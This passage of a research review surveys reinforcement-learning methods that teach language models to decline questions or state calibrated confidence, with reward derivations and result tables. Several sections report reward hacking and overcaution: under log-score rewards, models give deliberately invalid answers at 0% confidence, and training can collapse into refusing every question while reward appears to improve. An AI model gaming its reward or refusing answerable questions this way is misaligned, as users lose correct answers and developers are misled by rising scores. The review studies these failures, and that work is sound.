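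In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for declining, r, and kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1, which makes the threshold (1 + r)/2. They trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, and added "I don't know" as a fifth.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
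|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Neither model declined at a threshold of 25%, where declining never earns more on average than guessing blindly among the four options. Granite's abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% as the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. That range includes Granite's average accuracy before training, which was 46.8% without the option to decline. Qwen's accuracy under the same conditions was 67.5%, and its threshold never went above that.

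Declining every question, as Granite does, is a training failure. Even at a threshold of 65%, a model that accurately estimated its chance of being right would answer the questions where that chance was above the threshold.

Before training, Granite declined only 0.03% of MATH problems. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that appears in the model's samples, and after training with r = −0.25, Granite never declined. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on examples of "I don't know", which made abstentions common enough to reward. But when they built these examples from questions the model had answered incorrectly, it declined 44% of problems at r = −0.5, 81% at −0.25 and 96% at 0.

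### How training collapses into constant abstention

Gao and colleagues found a similar collapse when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. When each update used 64 questions, the model soon declined every question. Every response then earned the same reward, so the model stopped learning.

Larger batches prevented a complete collapse, but the reward still made the models decline many questions. In the main comparison, Llama declined 53.6% of questions and got 34.9% right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 83.0% and got 11.9% right, compared with 37.0% right when trained with the correctness reward.

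To find the cause, Gao and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and looked at the groups that contained both abstentions and attempts. The most common kind contained only abstentions and wrong answers. In such a group, an abstention always scores above the mean, so the update always favors declining, which they call the abstention trap. Their remedy changes the rewards according to whether any answer in the group is right.

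Under GRPO, the size of the penalty makes no difference in these groups. Suppose a group has w wrong answers with a reward of −λ, and a abstentions with a reward of 0, so that its size is G = w + a. Then

mean = −λw / G

standard deviation = λ√(wa) / G

advantage of an abstention = (λw / G) / (λ√(wa) / G) = √(w/a)

advantage of a wrong answer = −√(a/w)

In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, λ cancels, so the abstention's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.38, whether λ is 1 or 100. The advantages are also the same for any reward for declining that is above the reward for a wrong answer. Lowering the penalty to prevent a collapse therefore doesn't change the advantages in the groups that contribute most to it.

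The penalty does matter in groups with all three outcomes. Take a group with two right answers, three wrong answers and three abstentions:

| λ | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.16 | −1.12 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.69 | −1.29 |

At λ = 10, declining is nearly as good as being right, so the model has little incentive to attempt the question. Changing the reward for declining also changes the advantages for right and wrong answers, because all three depend on the same mean and standard deviation. *TIAR* (2026) reports a test in which abstentions earned more on harder questions. Compared with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, this lowered accuracy by 0.76% and improved the abstention score by only 0.15%.

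Che and colleagues examined what happens once the model rarely answers. A group then usually contains at most one answer among its abstentions. That answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, again regardless of the penalty. On average, the updates therefore favor answering whenever the model is right more than half the time. Suppose λ = 3, which is meant to make the model answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. If that chance is 60%, answering earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline, but the updates push it to answer.

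Dropping the division restores the penalty's meaning, but it doesn't prevent a collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues trained without the division on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. At λ = 20, the model ended up declining everything. At λ = 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only about 10% by step 300.

Part of this caution is appropriate, since a model that is right 20% of the time should decline when the threshold is 50%. But a question the model usually gets right rarely produces a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, so the trap doesn't directly explain why a model stops answering questions it knows. The habit of declining has to spread from hard questions to easy ones, much as the habit of answering seems to spread under the correctness reward.

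Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of questions the model usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal, so they could directly read its probability of answering. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering on 500 held-out questions of the easier kind fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

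One might expect the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy to stop this. Che and colleagues prove that it can fail to. Write the model's probability of answering as σ(v), where σ is the function from Platt scaling and v is a number that training adjusts. Let m be the average reward for answering, v₀ the reference copy's value of v, and β the strength of the penalty. For a single question, the push on v is

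σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The β term pulls the model back towards its old behavior, but the factor in front multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As the model stops answering, the pull back towards answering weakens along with the reward signal.

Their proof of collapse needs three conditions:

1. Answering every question would earn less than 0 on average.
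2. The decision to answer depends on parameters that different questions share.
3. Declining is something the model does during training, rather than a rule applied afterwards.

The MedMCQA results fit the first condition. If Granite had answered everything, its average reward would have been negative at r = 0, where it collapsed most of the way, and lower than the reward for declining at r = 0.3, where it collapsed completely. For Qwen, answering everything was better than declining everything at all four settings. The condition may also explain why Wei and colleagues saw no collapse with the same rewards Gao and colleagues used. Wei and colleagues' Llama model, which had retrieved documents, started with more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG, while Gao and colleagues' model, which had no documents, started with more wrong answers than right on NaturalQuestions.

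A collapse can be hard to notice because the average reward rises from below 0 towards 0 as the model stops answering. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement, so tracking coverage is also important. Recovery is possible but slow. A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed by step 10 and began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps. Che and colleagues chose their training questions so that the first condition held, and they haven't tested refusals in free-form text. Their remedy is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, and to apply a threshold only at deployment.

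### Training one model for every threshold

A student and a doctor may want the same model to use different confidence thresholds for answering, but a fixed penalty for wrong answers sets only one. Several researchers have therefore tried stating the threshold in the prompt.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) picked a random threshold t between 0 and 1 for each training example. The prompt gave the scoring rule: 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on mathematics problems. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the trained model declined about equally often whatever t was. It declined too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer scores 0, the same as declining.

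Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with penalties drawn from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Their model declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but its decline rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for separately trained models. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall.

They explain this by noting that a model that ignores the stated penalty is in effect training against the average one. This strategy is easy to learn, and the prompt makes no difference until training finds a better one. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, the average penalty is infinite, because t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. This may have contributed to the excess caution at t = 0, although GRPO's division would have softened the effect.

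Wu and colleagues then removed the threshold from the prompt. Their model answers every problem and states a confidence c, and a rule outside the model withholds the answer if c is below the user's threshold. To get a reward for c, they rescaled the payments to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which keeps the threshold at t. They then averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, counting the model as answering when t is below c and declining when it is above:

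reward if right = 2c − c²

reward if wrong = −c²

This is a form of the Brier score, and its average is highest when c equals the real chance of being right.

They tested the result on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The last column shows how often the model would have made the right choice if it had declined whenever its confidence was below 50%. The right choice is to answer when its answer is correct and decline when it is wrong.

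| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence | Right choice at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B, averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 72% |

The small model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Changing the reward didn't lower its accuracy, but a signal that doesn't require that change did nearly as well. When Wu and colleagues trained with PPO and the ordinary correctness reward, the reward that PPO's second network predicted at the end of an answer had an AUROC of 0.88. Its calibration error was 0.06, against 0.18 for the stated confidence.

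### Whether models obey a scoring rule in the prompt

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer has little effect without special training. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models, all now old, penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer and told them to maximize their expected score. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. On 1,273 medical questions, no model declined at any penalty, even though between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model with only 6% wrong answers loses about 5 points per question on average, while declining every question would score zero. Some models responded more to the penalty on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of these with no penalty and 20.8% at a penalty of 100.

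The leading models of 2025 did similarly poorly on benchmarks that penalize errors. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues published that year, penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, so a model that declined every question would score 0. Che and colleagues report that at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below 0. Under the same rule, o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −51 and −4 points per hundred questions on SimpleQA. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a more recent test in which Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models the scoring rule. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than if they had declined every question. The AA-Omniscience results predate the leading models of late 2026, so they are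 weak evidence of how those models would score.

Moon tested open models in more detail, using 12 saved versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below t, and said that an abstention would earn t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. At t = 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a one-line instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

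That looks like obedience to the rule, but the threshold itself had almost no effect. With the extra line in place, raising t from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the rate fell by 5.5 points, when it should have risen. On 40% of the questions, one version declined at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one. A model that followed the rule and had a fixed estimate of its chances would never do that.

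The models might have had no usable estimate of the chance that their answers were correct, so Moon supplied one in a prompt that also showed the model its own answer and stated the rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Some larger models did better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but when it had to estimate its own chances, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

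Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The tuned model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, from 64% of questions at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But its answer rate also depended on the wording of the prompt, and rose to 93% when Moon also asked for a reply of only a few words.

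## Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately

A rule outside the model can determine when the model declines, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but this works only if the model states its confidence accurately. The standard tool for training it to do so comes from forecasting.

### Scoring rules that favor honesty

A scoring rule takes a stated probability q and an outcome c, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and returns a penalty. The rule is proper if stating the real probability p gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other number gives a higher one.

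The Brier score's penalty for one answer is (q − c)². For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is 0 only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Penalizing the absolute difference between q and c fails this test. The expected penalty is p + (1 − 2p)q, which is linear in q. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, claiming 100% confidence gives the lowest expected penalty.

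### Adding the score to the correctness reward

Damani and colleagues combine the Brier score with the correctness reward in a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR):

reward = c − (q − c)²

A model that states confidence q receives a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Wu and colleagues derived the same two rewards by averaging over every threshold.

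If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². At that confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual probability, so the calibration term doesn't favor worse answers.

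The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, lacks this property. Its penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Subtracting it from the correctness reward gives an expected value, at honest confidence, of

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

or p minus the entropy of p.

| Chance of being right | Correctness reward alone | With Brier score | With log score |
|---|---|---|---|
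| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward if its chance of being right is below about 65%. In that case, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

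Damani and colleagues prove that, for every stated confidence q, the correctness bonus must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the log score, it is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

They tested this on a prediction game. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. After training with the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. After training with the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was perfect.

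The loophole doesn't always appear in practice. On HotpotQA, using the log score lowered accuracy only from 62.1% to 59.5% and raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.07. But when Pavlenko and colleagues used the log score on mathematics, training often ended with the model refusing to answer. Given an algebra problem, one model answered "Unable to determine" with a confidence of 0.001.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out a milder weakness in the Brier version. A right answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with the same confidence. The reward for improvement is also small on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under the correctness reward.

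One of their remedies multiplies the Brier term by one third, so the same improvement adds 0.036. The other gives a reward of 1 + β₁(2q − q²) for a right answer and −β₂q² for a wrong one, so right answers always get at least 1 and wrong answers at most 0. With this second reward, stating its true confidence maximizes a model's expected reward only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 67%.

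### What RLCR achieves on familiar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally comes with two paragraphs that contain the needed facts. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and the probability that the answer was correct. For comparison, they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of a model trained with the correctness reward.

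| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness reward, with second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones improved less. Stating 62.1% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21.

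On mathematics, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the second model, but it also reached 0.78 when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. All these results are for questions like those in training. On other kinds of questions, the model trained on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21.

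The reward contributes more to calibration than the written analysis does. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they told the model trained with the correctness reward to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the RLCR model wrote analyses throughout training, so this test doesn't show how well the reward would work if the model were trained without them.

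The correctness term is essential when training can change the answer. With the Brier score alone, a model that states its true probability of being correct, p, has an expected reward of −p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum of 0 when the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues applied this reward to the model they had already trained for correctness, it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and accuracy fell to 0%. When they applied the reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53.

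*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, also trains only the confidence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered trivia questions from TriviaQA, then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The reward was minus the log score's penalty, with q kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the penalty stayed finite. The log score was safe to use because each answer was fixed before the update, so the model couldn't gain by answering badly.

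ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Agreement among sampled answers did nearly as well at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.82, but it requires several answers per question. The method calibrated some other models less well, such as Qwen2.5-3B, whose ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.15. Like RLCR, the method needs a reference answer for every training question. Some later methods avoid this by using entropy as the target.

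### From a stated number to a refusal

Neither RLCR nor Rewarding Doubt rewards the model for declining. The developer chooses a threshold t after training, based, as with a ternary reward, on how harmful errors are. Software outside the model then shows the answer if the model's stated confidence q is at least t, and "I don't know" otherwise. For example, it would withhold an answer with 60% confidence from a user whose threshold is 75% but show it to a user whose threshold is 50%.

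Withholding answers below a confidence threshold works only if the model's stated confidence is accurate near that threshold. Damani and colleagues' model trained with the correctness reward stated 85–100% confidence in nearly every answer, so a 75% threshold would have withheld almost none of them.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

RLCR gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a badly chosen confidence also affects the training of the reasoning before it. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, three with 90% confidence and one with 10%. The first three each receive a reward of 0.99, and the last receives 0.19. The last response scores below the group's mean, so the update discourages its reasoning even though it led to a right answer.

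Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the conflict between accuracy and calibration is fundamental. They consider an overconfident model that tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Making right answers more common raises the model's average confidence, which is already too high. From this they derive that the updates for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions.

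The derivation holds accuracy fixed while confidence changes, which overstates the conflict. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it gives 90% confidence to right answers and 80% to wrong ones. Its average confidence is 85%, which is 35 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 60% and those two confidence levels stay the same, average confidence rises to 86% and the gap shrinks to 26 points. The problem of a shared advantage remains, but better accuracy doesn't by itself worsen calibration.

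Their remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), computes two advantages. One depends on correctness and applies only to the reasoning and answer. The other applies only to the confidence and comes from the reward

−|q − target|, where target = λ × (share of the group that is right) + (1 − λ) × c

The group's accuracy varies less than a single outcome, but it is the same for every answer to a question. Adding c lets the model learn to tell those answers apart. With λ = 0.5 and a group in which 60% of the answers are right, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones.

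The absolute difference causes a problem here too. If the model can't tell which of its answers are right, it gets the highest expected reward in this example by stating 80%, although its real chance of being right is 60%. With a squared difference, it would do best by stating 60%. Ma and colleagues' proof that the method leads to accurate confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and the absolute difference isn't one.

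Pavlenko and colleagues had also given the confidence its own advantage, by comparing each confidence score with those of other answers in the group that had the same outcome. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether RLCR lowers accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) each tested RLCR and DCPO on mathematics. The table gives accuracy, with ECE in brackets.

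| Study | Test | Correctness reward | RLCR | Separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlenko and colleagues | MATH500 | not reported | 75.0% (0.04) | 75.1% (0.03) |
| Ma and colleagues | 5 sets | 57.4% (0.37) | 56.5% (0.14) | 60.8% (0.13) |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 sets | 64.2% (0.32) | 65.3% (0.14) | 64.7% (0.12) |
| Fan and colleagues | 7 sets | 70.6% (0.20) | 68.2% (0.16) | 72.2% (0.22) |

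Separating the advantages gave clearly higher accuracy than RLCR in two of the four studies and made little difference in the other two. Ma and colleagues' result also depends on how they obtained confidence from the model trained with the correctness reward. That model scored 57.4% when it had to state a confidence, close to RLCR, but 60.4% when they took the confidence from its token probabilities. Separating the advantages therefore looks like a sensible precaution, but these results don't show that RLCR always lowers accuracy.

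### Confidence that clusters on a few values

Reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidence values that a model samples. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated values clustered at the same few high numbers for wrong answers as for right ones.

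They show why this habit persists. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states the value qᵢ, uᵢ the expected reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all values. The push on the score that determines πᵢ is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

If the model states 30% confidence once in a thousand responses, the probability πᵢ of that statement is 0.001, so the training update towards 30% is tiny even where 30% would be right. A similar factor slows a model's return to answering once it has stopped.

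Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but didn't raise its AUROC, because the model mostly moved its confidence among a few common values. The model also lowered its confidence too little on harder questions. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a set of hard science and mathematics problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

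1. Sample 50 responses to each question from the original model.
2. Replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness.
3. Choose equal numbers of responses for each confidence value, since 61% of these targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
4. Train the model to state the new confidence after every response, but to imitate the reasoning only of right ones.

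The model therefore starts reinforcement learning with a wide range of confidence values. Wang and colleagues tried this with five methods, and it improved calibration and AUROC in all of them. For RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09, AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86, and accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. For DCPO, AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Fine-tuning alone left ECE at 0.14, so both stages contributed.

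### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues attribute the problem to having the model write its confidence as text. If a model writes "90%" and its answer is wrong, the reward makes "90%" less likely but doesn't show whether 80% or 30% would have been better unless the model also samples those numbers. Random variation in the stated number also adds to the penalty. If a model states 60% half the time and 80% the other half for answers that are right 70% of the time, its expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it always stated 70%.

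Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and computes the confidence from the probabilities the model gives them after its answer and analysis:

q = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

The number q can take any value between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can use gradient descent to directly reduce the squared difference between q and its target, which has the same form as DCPO's. Ordinary reinforcement learning still trains the reasoning and the answer, with more weight on responses whose outcome differs sharply from q, such as confident mistakes.

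A drawback of the mixed target is that it pulls each confidence towards the question's average accuracy. Fan and colleagues derive the confidence that minimizes the squared difference from this target. With equal weights and groups of eight answers, that confidence is about 80% for an answer that is 95% likely to be right, on a question the model gets right 60% of the time.

The following results are for mathematics. The middle columns show accuracy when the model answers only the 50% or 80% of questions it is most confident about. The last column counts the thresholds that give different sets of answers.

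| Training | Accuracy at 50% coverage | Accuracy at 80% coverage | Usable thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 92.7% | 91.5% | 21 |
| RLCR | 95.2% | 91.0% | 15 |
| DCPO | 95.8% | 94.1% | 22 |
| CREDO | 98.6% | 96.2% | 372 |

Part of CREDO's lead comes from solving more problems. In a single run without the extra weight on surprising outcomes, its accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1%, about the same as DCPO's. Its AUROC was still 0.90, compared with 0.85 for DCPO, which suggests that the two-token confidence helps even without the gain in accuracy.

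Developers can get some of the benefit without retraining. Fan and colleagues used the other models' probabilities for each digit of the confidence to compute a weighted average, instead of sampling a single number. For the model trained only with the correctness reward, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86, higher than the 0.83 for RLCR's written confidence. ECE hardly changed, so a developer would still need to rescale the confidence before applying a threshold such as 75%.

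On programming problems at 80% coverage, 68.6% of CREDO's answers were right, compared with 67.9% of DCPO's, a difference too small to be reliable. But DCPO gave half of its answers on these problems the same highest confidence value, so no threshold could select a more accurate subset from that half.

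## Putting disagreement among samples into the reward for declining

A fixed ternary reward gives "I don't know" the same value on every question, whether the model nearly always gets that question right or never does. Developers can vary this value by sampling several answers to each question and comparing them. They have used the samples to label questions before training, to inform a separate reward model, to check how many other samples agree with each answer, and to check whether the model ever gets the question right. Labeling questions before training requires known right answers only to choose a threshold, while the other three approaches require a known right answer for every training question.

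### Entropy as a label

Tjandra and colleagues developed an early version in 2024, which later papers call SE-Tuning. It uses ordinary fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning:

1. For each training question, sample one answer at a temperature of 0.1, the "standard response", and ten more at a temperature of 1.
2. Cluster the ten answers by meaning and compute their semantic entropy.
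3. If the entropy is above a threshold τ, pair the question with "I don't know the answer". Otherwise, pair it with the standard response.
4. Fine-tune the model to reproduce these pairs.

None of these steps uses a right answer, but choosing τ does. Tjandra and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of nine thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25. They kept the threshold with the lowest "accuracy-engagement distance" on 500 graded questions. For a model that gets C of N questions right and I wrong,

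distance = √[(I² + (N − C)²) / (2N²)]

The distance is 0 if the model gets everything right, 1 if it gets everything wrong, and 0.71 if it declines everything. For a model that never declines, it equals the error rate. Choosing τ this way also fixes an answering threshold, because declining a question lowers the expected distance only if the model's chance of being right is below I / (I + N − C). This threshold is 50% for a model that answers everything and lower for one that already declines some questions. A developer who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 90% would have to choose τ differently.

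On questions like those in training, SE-Tuning helped a little. For answers of a few words, it lowered the average distance from 0.467 to 0.428. For full sentences, the distance fell from 0.380 to 0.364 when a 70-billion-parameter model clustered the answers, but rose to 0.411 when a much smaller model did. R-Tuning, an older method that teaches the model to decline questions it got wrong, had distances of 0.469 for short answers and 0.399 for full sentences.

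Because the developer fixes the labels before training, the model can't learn to manipulate them, but training on them preserves any mistake the model makes consistently. If it always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, fine-tuning trains it to keep giving that answer.

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) used the same labels for a reinforcement learning baseline they call GRPO-SE. The model writes an answer and marks it "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as declining. They give no formula for the reward, but their description suggests that the model is rewarded for "unsure" on high-entropy questions and for "sure" on low-entropy ones. Every sample for a question has the same entropy, but the samples can have different marks, so their rewards can differ, and GRPO learns from those differences. If the reward depends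 only on the mark, a model can get the full reward while giving wrong answers.

To compare such methods, An and Xu introduced a metric called F1_rel. They call a test question "known" if the original model got it right and "unknown" otherwise, then count what the trained model does:

| | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Unknown questions | no symbol | N₄ | N₅ |

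One score measures how well the model keeps answering known questions, and another how well it declines unknown ones:

F1_ans = 2N₁ / (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

F1_abs = 2N₅ / (N₃ + N₄ + 2N₅)

F1_rel is their harmonic mean:

F1_rel = 2 × F1_ans × F1_abs / (F1_ans + F1_abs)

Suppose the original model got 50 of 100 questions right. After training, it answers 40 of those 50 correctly and 2 wrongly, and declines 8. Of the other 50, it declines 35 and gets 15 wrong. F1_ans, F1_abs and F1_rel are then all about 0.75. A model that always answers or always declines has an F1_rel of 0. An and Xu multiply the scores by 100.

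The models were trained and tested on Pararel, a set of questions about simple factual relations. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO-SE had an F1_rel of 79.0 and SE-Tuning 76.5. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SE-Tuning scored higher, at 76.6 to GRPO-SE's 73.9. Turning the labels into a reward therefore gave no consistent advantage on questions like those used in training.

### Entropy as an input to a reward model

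In UALIGN, the method of Xue and colleagues, a separate reward model judges whether each answer is right, and entropy is one of the things it considers. The training has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question. Compute their semantic entropy and the "confidence score", the share that are right. If none is right, change the reference answer to "Sorry, I don't know".
2. Train one model to predict the confidence score from the question alone, and another to predict the entropy.
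3. Train the reward model to judge an answer from the question, the answer and both numbers.
4. Train the answering model with PPO, giving it the two predicted numbers in its prompt.

The reward for answer y to question x is

r = θ(x, y, c, e) − β × KL

Here θ is the reward model's output, c and e are the predicted confidence score and entropy, and β × KL is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

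Xue and colleagues expected entropy to help when the model knows an answer but rarely gives it. Suppose four of ten samples are right. If the other six are all different, the right answer is the most common one and the entropy is 1.75 nats. If the other six all give the same wrong answer, the entropy is 0.67 nats. The confidence score is 0.4 in both cases, so only the entropy shows that the most common answer may be worth giving in the first.

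To test this, they removed each number in turn. In the table below, "precision" is the share of known questions (those with at least one right sample) that the model answers correctly. "Truthfulness" is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly or rightly declines. The figures are averages over three question sets that also supplied the training data.

| Numbers used | Llama-3-8B: precision / truthfulness | Mistral-7B: precision / truthfulness |
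|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary PPO) | 68.0% / 41.7% | 68.1% / 39.5% |
| Entropy only | 67.5% / 41.0% | 65.5% / 38.8% |
| Confidence score only | 70.2% / 44.3% | 68.4% / 40.6% |
| Both | 70.7% / 43.7% | 70.8% / 41.8% |

Removing entropy from the full method barely changed Llama's results, lowering precision by 0.6 points and raising truthfulness by 0.5. For Mistral, precision fell by 2.4 points and truthfulness by 1.2. Using entropy without the confidence score produced worse results than ordinary PPO on all four measures.

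The reward model's accuracy follows the same pattern. For Llama, it averaged 76.3% with neither entropy nor the confidence score, 75.9% with entropy alone, 80.0% with the confidence score alone and 81.7% with both. Most of UALIGN's benefit therefore comes from the confidence score, which requires correct answers to compute, and entropy helps only when combined with it.

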